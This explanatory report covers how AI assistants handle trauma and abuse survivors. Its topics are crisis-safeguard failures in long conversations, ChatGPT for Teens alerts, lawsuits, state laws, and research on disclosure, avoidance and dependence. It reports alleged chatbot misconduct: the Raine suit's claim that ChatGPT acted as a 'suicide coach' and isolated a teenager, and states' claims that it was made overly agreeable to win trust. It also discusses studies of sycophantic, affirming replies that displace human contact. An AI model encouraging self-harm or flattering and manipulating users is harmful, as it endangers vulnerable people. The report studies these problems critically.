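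Long conversations are harder. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic's published tests show how large the gap can be. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses in its December 2025 report:

| Model | Single message with clear risk | Conversation of several messages | Real conversation that had already gone badly |
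|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 70% |

The two models look almost equally safe on single messages. The newer one did much better in long conversations, but it still failed to correct the problems in 30% of the long conversations that an older model had mishandled. Both models are now out of date, and Anthropic designed these tests to be difficult. For survivors, the results for long conversations matter most, because people rarely mention suicide in their first message about an assault.

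Risk can also build up across separate conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT can now use "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs, which the company keeps for a limited time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%. The company does not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 30% to 42% or from 70% to 97%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A summary that confused what a survivor did with what someone did to her could lead the assistant to treat her as dangerous.

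The most critical recent evaluation is of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026 with alerts to parents for dangerous chats. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the nonprofit Common Sense Media, used more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch and rated the product an unacceptable risk. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that parents received two alerts across 450 safety prompts.

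OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work. This may be partly right, since reviewers could have good reasons not to alert anyone about a new account with no history. But a real child may also disclose on the first day. The lack of an alert is dangerous mainly because parents may take it as a sign that their child is safe. If a parent is the abuser, though, the child might be safer without an alert.

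### When a helpline number feels like rejection

An assistant can follow its crisis policy exactly and still leave someone feeling dismissed. Hepburn reports in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* that John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard's Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, summed up the usual reply to a suicidal user as "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". In early 2025, when she typed that she was suicidal and needed help, Claude displayed a notice that she had reached her message limit until one o'clock. Companies should be able to exempt messages like this from the limit.

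A survivor may find a referral especially upsetting. She chose a chatbot because people had blamed her or because she could not face telling them, and when she tells it the worst thing she has said so far, the chatbot sends her to a person. If the reply is clearly a standard message, she may also conclude that she has said something forbidden. She will probably not call the helpline, and next time she may leave out the word "suicide".

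When a disclosure reveals danger, the assistant should not carry on as though nothing had happened. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media criticised ChatGPT for Teens for inviting teenagers to stay in the chat "even in crisis situations". Whether staying is right depends on whether the conversation brings the survivor closer to a person who can help. Instead of asking another question about her childhood, the assistant can ask directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, explain what happens when someone contacts a helpline, help her write the first sentence she would say, and remain available while she waits for an answer.

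### Why "leave now" can be dangerous advice

Calling the police or leaving an abuser can make things worse, even though both seem like obvious advice. In an immediate attack, though, the police may be the only people who can help. In 2003 Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues compared 220 women killed by a partner or former partner in 11 American cities with 343 abused women who had survived. The risk of being killed was about nine times as high for women who had separated from a highly controlling partner after living with him. Some of them probably left because the violence was already getting worse. Staying has obvious dangers too, so the result is a reason to plan the departure rather than to stay.

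In an experiment in Milwaukee in the late 1980s, police officers who attended minor domestic assaults arrested or warned the suspect according to a random assignment. Lawrence Sherman and Heather Harris followed up 1,125 victims and found in 2015 that those whose partners had been arrested were 64% more likely to have died since than those whose partners had been warned. Few of the deaths were homicides, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Policing has changed since the experiment, and the finding may not apply to severe violence, but it undermines the idea that arrest is always the cautious choice. A survivor may also have other reasons to hesitate before calling the police, such as her immigration status or doubt that officers will believe her.

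Safety planning covers details that generic advice leaves out. An advocate might help a caller choose a time when her partner is at work, a neighbour who will respond to a code word, a place to keep documents and medicines, and a way to collect the children. Having some of these details on a phone he checks can be dangerous. Marcantonio and colleagues found that general assistants mostly gave accurate, evidence-based answers to questions about partner and sexual violence, which is encouraging. But a woman can't learn from a correct explanation of protection orders whether applying for one this week will provoke her partner.

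Ruth, the chatbot on the National Domestic Violence Hotline's website, is an attempt to do better. The Parasol Cooperative, a nonprofit of survivors, advocates and technologists, built it for people living with abuse, and it works in more than 80 languages. In a five-week pilot, visitors started nearly 8,000 chats, over nine times what the Hotline had expected, and sent about ten messages in each. The Hotline reports that 78% of users found the replies helpful. One user wrote that she had been too afraid to talk to someone about her feelings.

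There is real demand for these chatbots. A founder of Aimee, a chatbot similar to Ruth, told Nonprofit Quarterly that many people never approach a domestic violence service because "they don't want to talk to someone". The satisfaction figure is weaker evidence of safety. Prakash's team judged most of Ruth's answers inadequate, as it did those of three other chatbots. *The Use of AI Chatbots in Domestic Violence and Sexual Assault Contexts* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, compared six chatbots, including Ruth, ChatGPT and Gemini, with the guidance expected of a trained advocate and found that none matched it.

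Ruth's main advantage may be that it appears beside the phone number and live chat of the service that would take over. It also encourages users to contact an advocate when they safely can. A general assistant has to send a user to another website, where they start again with a stranger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could shorten that step by connecting users directly to an advocate, with a summary that they have read and agreed to share.

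### What the lawsuits allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from his family, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In their complaint, they also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility and responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

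These are the two sides' claims, not findings by a court, but they do not entirely contradict each other. A system could detect the danger hundreds of times and suggest help a hundred times without any person finding out. If both numbers are right, counting referrals is a poor way to measure whether a crisis process works.

In a similar case against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, a judge allowed most of a family's claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) and a partner organisation filed seven more suits over ChatGPT that November, and Tech Justice Law announced another three in October 2026.

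State governments have since sued OpenAI too. Florida did so in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion to win users' trust, and that it misled consumers about the risks. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

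The states' legal theory matters to survivors because it treats the warmth that makes people confide in ChatGPT as part of the harm, even though the reported allegations are mainly about children, delusions, medical advice and violence. If the courts accept this theory, OpenAI might make ChatGPT colder, which would be a loss for survivors, or might pair its warmth with better help. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that Arizona is the only one of the eight with a Democratic attorney general, and that 42 attorneys general joined the comparable litigation against Meta in 2023.

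Another case tests whether a chatbot company has a duty to warn. Since a 1976 California decision, *Tarasoff v. Regents*, many American states have required or allowed therapists to act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. In this case, a woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If a court imposed such a duty, companies would have a strong incentive to report more conversations, including survivors' angry ones.

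### What state laws require

Five American states passed relevant laws in 2025. Two are about companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship, and three are about therapy or mental health care:

| State | Which systems | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York | AI companions designed to simulate a lasting, human-like relationship | Detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service; state regularly that it is not human |
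| California | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Publish and follow a protocol on suicide and self-harm, including referral; remind known minors to take breaks; report yearly from July 2027 |
| Illinois | Therapy, including therapy offered through AI | Only licensed professionals may provide it, and they may not leave therapeutic conversations to AI |
| Nevada | AI offered as mental or behavioural health care | Providers may not claim that it can give professional care |
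| Utah | Chatbots that a user would reasonably take to offer therapy | Disclose that it is AI; limits on advertising and on selling users' data |

Whether these laws cover ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini depends on each law's definitions. California's law is the most likely to cover them because its definition is based on what a chatbot is capable of, and an assistant that remembers a user and comforts her arguably qualifies. New York's definition is based on what the system is designed to do, and it exempts products designed and marketed mainly for purposes such as research or efficiency, so a company has more room to argue that its assistant is not covered. The Illinois, Nevada and Utah laws fit products sold as therapists. They probably don't cover a general assistant that people use for therapy, but they could if the company advertised it as a counsellor.

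The New York and California laws set a low minimum. An assistant can comply by showing a helpline number, even if the user experiences this as rejection. Neither law requires a person to read the conversation or call anyone, and neither requires a safety check for someone living with a violent partner. California's yearly reports will show how often companies refer users to crisis services, but not how many users then contact those services.

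### Should an assistant alert someone automatically?

The case for automatic alerts is strongest when nobody else knows about the danger. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist and parents could have acted on what she typed if they had known about it. A person in a severe crisis may not be able to choose well, and a suicidal impulse often passes, so a friend who comes over that evening may save someone who is later glad to be alive. Trusted Contact would not help a person who never opened the settings to turn it on.

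The harms are unusually serious for survivors. Many of them confide in a chatbot because doing so won't lead anyone to intervene. If people learn that certain words bring the police, some will stop using those words, much as soldiers seemed to hold back on official forms, and the system will then miss people it was built to find. No study has measured how large this effect would be for chatbots.

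An alert can also go to someone who is a danger to the user. A woman may have named her husband as her Trusted Contact when their relationship was better. A message that self-harm came up gives him a reason to demand her phone and something to use against her in a custody hearing. The reviewers at OpenAI may not know that he is dangerous, especially if she has avoided writing about him.

Crisis lines suggest a more moderate approach. The 988 line reports that fewer than 2% of its calls lead to an emergency response, because counsellors talk with callers before deciding to override their wishes and can usually agree on a plan. A company should be slower than a counsellor to act against an adult's wishes, because its assistant cannot judge tone of voice and its reviewers read the transcript without talking to the user. The false alarms in the earlier calculation are another reason to be slow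 to intervene.

Alerts about adults should therefore normally require their consent in advance, and they should be warned before an alert is sent. An exception makes sense for an imminent threat to life, but only if a trained person has reviewed the case, and the company should publish how often it uses the exception and how often it was wrong to do so. Children need more protection, and alerts should go to a child protection service when a parent may be the abuser.

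Companies could also ask about alerts while the user is calm instead of leaving the option in a menu. They should ask whom to contact and who must never be told. OpenAI's description of Trusted Contact doesn't mention a list of people to exclude, which a survivor whose husband, mother or pastor has sided with the abuser may need more than a contact.

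## Does talking to a chatbot help recovery or take its place?

Most conversations about trauma never reach a crisis. A survivor may talk to a chatbot for months about nightmares, shame and the streets she now avoids without ever being in immediate danger. Whether these conversations help her depends on what counts as help.

Disclosure is telling a listener about the trauma. Feeling heard is the sense that the listener understood, and it can come within minutes. Recovery from PTSD is slower. As a survivor recovers, she has traumatic memories less often, sleeps better, and returns to things she had given up. She could disclose to a chatbot every night and feel heard each time without any change in her symptoms. Researchers have mostly measured feeling heard, because they can ask about it as soon as a chat ends.

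### What a single conversation can do

In a much-cited 2018 experiment, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested whether sharing feelings with a chatbot helps as much as sharing them with a person. Every participant typed to a human, as Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, but the researchers told some that their partner was a chatbot. They asked some participants to discuss their feelings about something that worried them and others to describe their schedule for the day. Those who discussed their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood than those who described their schedules. Whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a person made no difference to this benefit or to how much they disclosed.

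A human wrote every reply, so the experiment shows the effect of believing that one is talking to a chatbot, much as the experiment with Ellie did. Ho acknowledged that the software of the time could not have replied as well, but that is much less of a concern now. The sample size is a bigger problem. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, 98 people took part, so about 49 heard each description of their partner. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.57 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for human partners. The experiment also did not follow participants after the conversation ended.

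Research on expressive writing gives a reason to measure the effects of disclosure over months as well as immediately. In 1986 James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall asked 46 students to write for 15 minutes on four consecutive days, some about trivial subjects and some about a traumatic experience. Those who wrote about both the facts of the trauma and their feelings about it felt worse straight afterwards, but visited the student health centre less often over the next six months. Later studies found smaller benefits. When Joanne Frattaroli pooled 146 randomised studies in 2006, the average benefit was about 0.15 standard deviations.

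Nobody replied to what those students wrote, so part of what a survivor gains from telling a chatbot may come simply from putting the experience into words. The students also felt low after writing, which is a reason not to judge a conversation by how someone feels when it ends.

A reply may still add some benefit. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites two studies in which people in a bad mood benefited more from telling a robot than from writing in a journal or on social media. The kind of reply also seems to matter. In the 2014 paper *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, messages that helped people see a stressful event differently could reduce their distress, but soothing messages did little more than no reply.

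Language models are good at making people feel heard. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people who read replies to incidents of verbal harassment felt more heard by language models than by human experts (5.43 against 4.15) and more able to cope (5.45 against 3.83). But feeling able to cope is a prediction, and these scores do not measure whether anyone coped better with later harassment.

### When people know the empathy comes from AI

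People who use ChatGPT know they aren't writing to a person, and this makes the same words worth a little less to them. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. Participants rated a reply as more empathic and supportive when it was labeled as human-written. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. A chatbot therefore probably loses little by leaving out "I feel your pain" and explaining accurately why people freeze during trauma.

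*Attitudes towards AI counseling* reports a similar penalty for a whole conversation. People who knew their counsellor was a chatbot rated its support 6.34, while those who believed the same chatbot was human rated it 7.12, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions with an unseen partner. Students felt closer to their partner by the end even when they knew it was an AI, though less close than when they thought it was human. Two details limit how far this applies to survivors. The AI created closeness by disclosing a great deal about the lives of invented students, which an honest assistant cannot do. The researchers also excluded anyone with mental health problems or in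 therapy, which would rule out most people with PTSD.

In all these studies, the researchers decided who received which kind of support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they wanted to share a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned the partner at random. Among the 944 people in the main analysis, those who wanted the AI and got it felt the most empathy from their partner and enjoyed the conversation most. Those who wanted a human but got the AI rated it about the same as others rated human partners, though they were somewhat more satisfied. The AI's replies were equally empathic in both groups, so the difference came from how people reacted to them.

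Perceived non-judgment and expected emotional support were the two strongest predictors of whether people chose the AI or a human. Those who chose the AI expected a human to be far more judgmental, while those who chose the human expected no difference. Survivors who go to a chatbot because they dread judgment may therefore be the ones who feel best afterwards, and their satisfaction does not reliably predict what others would experience.

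Between 63% and 76% of participants chose the AI, but the alternative was a stranger. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports four studies in which people preferred empathy from a human, even though they rated the AI's replies as better.

### What exposure teaches and avoidance prevents

Feeling understood is pleasant, but the best-tested treatments for PTSD work in other ways. One of them, prolonged exposure, which the psychologist Edna Foa developed, usually takes 8 to 15 sessions. The patient closes her eyes and describes the traumatic memory aloud in the present tense, several times, and listens to a recording of this at home. She and the therapist also rank the safe situations she has been avoiding, and she enters them one by one, starting with an easier one and staying in each until the fear eases.

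In exposure therapy, a patient learns through experience what she couldn't learn just by being told: that remembering the assault is not the same as being assaulted, that her distress rises but also falls, that she can bear it, and that a crowded shop is not dangerous. In cognitive processing therapy, she learns this by questioning what she has concluded from the trauma.

Avoidance keeps a survivor from learning that her fear would fade. When a memory of the trauma returns, she feels dread and does something to make it stop, such as leaving a shop, having a drink or picking up her phone. The relief reinforces whatever she did, so she does it sooner next time and always escapes before the fear can fade. Keeping away from a former partner who is still violent is different, because the danger is real and no therapist would ask her to get used to it.

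A survivor who types alone may be confronting the trauma rather than avoiding it. In written exposure therapy, a patient follows a therapist's instructions and writes about the same trauma for 30 minutes in each of five sessions. In 2018, Denise Sloan and colleagues compared it with cognitive processing therapy in 126 adults with PTSD. The writing worked about as well, and only 6% of patients dropped out, compared with 40% in the longer treatment. But these patients wrote in detail and kept writing until time was up. A chatbot replies every few sentences, often with comfort, and can interrupt the person just as the memory becomes difficult.

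A survivor who talks to a chatbot is not always giving up a treatment that would have cured her. In 2022, Paula Schnurr and colleagues published a trial of the two main trauma therapies in 916 American veterans. Symptoms fell with both, but 56% of patients dropped out of prolonged exposure and 47% dropped out of cognitive processing therapy. Many other people never get a first appointment, and their realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all, or drinking.

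### One week, used two ways

The same chatbot can help a survivor approach what she fears or avoid it. Suppose a woman was assaulted by a colleague two years ago and has told nobody. On Monday she smells his aftershave on the bus. The table shows two ways her week could go.

| Day | Seeking relief | Rehearsing |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Gets off the bus and types until the panic passes, then walks home | Gets off, does one grounding exercise with the assistant, and catches the next bus |
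| Tuesday | Asks whether buses are safe, and asks again five times before bed | Works out two sentences she would like a friend to hear |
| Wednesday | Wakes from a nightmare at three and chats until five | Wakes from a nightmare at three, chats for ten minutes and goes back to bed |
| Thursday | A friend suggests dinner; asks the assistant to write an excuse | Accepts, and practises the first sentence while the assistant plays the friend |
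| Friday | Walks to work in the rain, and reads that she is right to protect her peace | Takes the bus with the phone in her bag |
| Saturday | Describes the assault again, stopping when the reply soothes her | Tells her friend, who says something clumsy and then listens |
| Sunday | Feels understood, and has seen no one since Friday | Drafts an email asking a clinic about its waiting list |

In both versions she discloses and probably feels heard, but what happens after the chat differs. Every conversation in the middle column makes it easier for her to avoid the bus or the friend, although each reply could be kind and sensible on its own. Real weeks are less clear-cut. Comfort at three in the morning is a good use of a chatbot, but it becomes a problem if she needs it every time.

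Therapists already recommend something like the right-hand column. *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026), written by a therapist for Psychiatric Times, suggests using a chatbot to find words for a feeling, organise thoughts before a session or role-play a difficult conversation, but not to seek reassurance at every discomfort. The friend has to be someone safe to tell, since a blaming reaction could set the survivor back. The rehearsal should include what the survivor will say if dinner goes badly.

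A survivor who confides only in a chatbot can't find out whether people would judge them as harshly as they fear. Experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that this fear can be exaggerated: after talking to a human stranger, participants rated that person about one standard deviation less judgmental than they had expected a human to be. The listeners had been told to be supportive, though, and not every friend is. Participants who had wanted to talk to a human also received less emotional support than they had hoped for.

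Talking to a chatbot can also take the place of talking to a person. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 592 people discuss a personal situation with an AI and then imagine raising it with someone close to them. After talking to a version that affirmed their views, people were more likely to feel that they had already talked enough (d = 0.26) than after talking to a neutral one. They also expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (d = 0.18). Both effects are small and came from a single chat.

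### A model from anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder

The middle column resembles a pattern that Golden and Aboujaoude proposed in 2026 for anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which a person has intrusive doubts and feels driven to settle them. In their model, repeated conversations with a general chatbot reinforce avoidance. Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist who has run an OCD clinic at Stanford, explains the idea to Hepburn, in *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*. It works roughly like this:

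1. A doubt arises, such as whether the stove is off.
2. The person asks the chatbot, which replies at once and sounds certain.
3. The anxiety drops, which rewards the asking.
4. The relief fades. The person has not learned that the doubt would have passed by itself, or that not knowing is bearable.
5. When the doubt returns, only the same instant reassurance will calm it, so the person asks again.

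Other people normally interrupt this cycle. A husband who has confirmed three or four times that the stove is off will stop answering, and his wife will feel embarrassed to ask again. A chatbot keeps answering, and the perceived non-judgment that lets a survivor speak at all also removes the embarrassment that would have led her to stop. One of Aboujaoude's patients, a perfectionist who used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip, now spends ten to twelve because the chatbot always offers another route to compare.

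The evidence for the model comes from clinical observation and early research. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* describes a patient whose repeated requests for reassurance fit the model well, but a case report cannot show how common this is. In a larger test, published in August 2026, researchers ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and 30 simulated user profiles. They found that the chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. The profiles covered OCD, depression, psychosis, mania and insecure attachment, but not PTSD.

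Applying the model to PTSD is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, because relief rewards avoidance in PTSD in the same way. But a survivor who describes an assault is at least partly facing the memory, whereas someone with OCD who asks about the stove is trying to get rid of a doubt. The survivor's questions about safety may also have a factual answer that matters, so asking "Am I safe tonight?" is not a compulsion if her former partner has found out where she lives.

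### Loneliness as cause and effect

Dependence here means relying on a chatbot in a way that displaces other support or is hard to reduce despite harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the largest experiment on it, a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and analysed data from 981 of them. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged over 300,000 messages, about 11 a day each. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

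None of the assigned conditions significantly changed any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whatever their assigned condition. People who trusted it more also did worse on dependence and problematic use.

This result does not prove that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers assigned the topic and the voice but not the number of minutes. A terrible month could lead someone both to chat longer and to see fewer friends. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT made the average person more or less lonely. Many of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or were excluded for missing too many daily sessions, which probably removed those who found the exercise tedious.

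Shi and colleagues later used the same trial to study whether people would take a personal problem to an AI or a person. Participants could choose both. In the group assigned to personal conversations, the share who would choose an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a person fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Preferences hardly changed in the non-personal group. Because topics were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that confiding in a chatbot makes people more inclined to do so again. However, the study measured only what people said they would do, and personal conversations caused no detectable rise in loneliness over the same four weeks.

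Preferences shifted more toward AI among people whose chatbot often validated their feelings. The odds of choosing an AI at the end roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in validating replies. People who expressed more feelings would have received more validation, so the replies may not have caused the shift. If they did, the kind of reply that best suits a first disclosure would also make people more likely to take their second to the chatbot.

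Longer studies give mixed evidence on whether chatbot use comes before loneliness or distress, or follows it. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, increased use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. They call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. In a study of Chinese adolescents reviewed in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

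Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had stayed heavily involved with their characters reported lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person accounted for most of this link. One standard deviation more of intense use went with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and one standard deviation more of contact went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplied together, these give a very weak indirect link of about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers also measured use, contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so low well-being may have led people to see others less and use the chatbot more.

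To separate cause from effect, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat daily with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming. But the study was short, and its participants had not sought out a companion. A survivor who has nobody else to tell might become attached far more quickly.

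Together, these studies provide stronger evidence that lonely and distressed people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely. For a survivor, both could happen, one after the other. PTSD might keep her at home, and the chatbot could then make staying there more bearable, giving her less reason to go out.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Some people who confide in chatbots say it has helped them a great deal. In 2024 Steven Siddals and colleagues published interviews with 19 people who had used generative chatbots, including several general assistants, for their mental health. Some described better relationships and healing from trauma or loss. Satisfied users are more likely to volunteer for such interviews, and the study didn't measure their symptoms, but these limitations don't justify dismissing all their accounts as mistaken.

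Findings on companion apps are more mixed. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research that included interviews with 18 users, who had often started using the apps while grieving or lonely, or after a break-up. The researchers also compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of similar groups. Replika users wrote more and more about their relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

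There is fairly good evidence that talking to a chatbot comforts people in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who chatted daily for a week rated themselves less lonely after each chat than before it. Loneliness also declined gradually in the comparison group, perhaps because a researcher's daily questions felt like someone checking in.

Purpose-built chatbots have done better than that in trials. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested four weeks of treatment with Therabot, a generative chatbot designed for therapy, in a trial of 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. Eight weeks after the start, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, larger improvements than on the waiting list. Waiting-list comparisons tend to make any treatment look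 more effective, since people on the list know they are getting nothing. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a 2026 feasibility trial, made a tougher comparison between an AI therapy app and ChatGPT, and found no significant fall in anxiety in either group.

Neither of those trials was designed to treat PTSD, but digital treatment for it can work. In 2022 Jonathan Bisson and colleagues reported on 196 British adults with mild to moderate PTSD after a single traumatic event. By 16 weeks, those who worked through an online programme with up to about three hours of a therapist's time had improved about as much as those who saw a therapist for a full course. The programme included exposure exercises, and a person checked that patients were doing them.

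These successes don't carry over to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Clinicians wrote and checked much of the dialogue that trained Therabot, and staff monitored its conversations. The online programme had a fixed order and an end, whereas users direct their conversations with a general assistant. The worrying findings about Replika and Character.AI don't transfer neatly either, because those apps offer characters that play friends and lovers, whereas most people use ChatGPT for something else. The trial with OpenAI used ChatGPT, and Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, but the participants were members of the public who weren't selected for PTSD.

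### Signs of useful and displacing use

Time spent is a poor measure. An hour spent preparing for a first therapy session is better spent than ten minutes composing an excuse. A survivor, or someone who knows about her chats, could look back over a month and ask:

- Is there a person who knows something they didn't know before, or has she cancelled on people more often?
- Has she gone back to any place or activity she had been avoiding?
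- Does the same question keep returning, and does each answer calm her for less time?
- Can she wait an hour before opening the app when a memory comes?
- Do plans from the chats ever happen?

A survivor could also fill in the PTSD Checklist each month, which would show whether her symptoms change while she feels heard. These signs are inferred from how exposure and avoidance work, and nobody has validated them for chatbot use. They would be misleading in some cases. A woman whose husband reads her messages may have no safe person to tell, in which case her chats don't replace talking to someone. For a survivor in treatment, a temporary rise in distress may mean that the exposure is working.

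Companies could build some of this into their assistants. Aboujaoude wants developers to reduce sycophancy and to add a little friction when a conversation goes round in circles. He also suggests that users type their own instructions, telling the chatbot to limit a subject or remind them to take a break. After the fifth question about the bus, an assistant might reply:

> You've asked me this a few times tonight, and my answers seem to help only for a little while. Nothing you've told me suggests the bus is more dangerous than it was this morning. Would you like to see what happens to the fear if you wait ten minutes? You can come back either way. If something has happened that makes you think you're in danger, I'd like to hear about that first.

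The reply answers the question once more because a refusal could sound like the impatience she came to a chatbot to escape. It also allows for the possibility that the threat is real. We don't know whether such a prompt would help a survivor or merely annoy her. Shi and colleagues suggest that assistants encourage users who bring them emotional problems to talk to people as well, which makes sense if the assistant first asks whether the user has anyone safe to talk to.

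In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, or to use no AI. Afterward, people with the affirming AI were less satisfied with their real-life social contact than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. The difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. But because the versions had the same instructions on tone, the result suggests that a company could help users stay satisfied with their social contact by making an assistant less sycophantic, without making it cold.

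A company that chooses a less affirming style for its chatbot may displease users. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them best. Survivors who have been blamed would have more reason than most to make the same choice.
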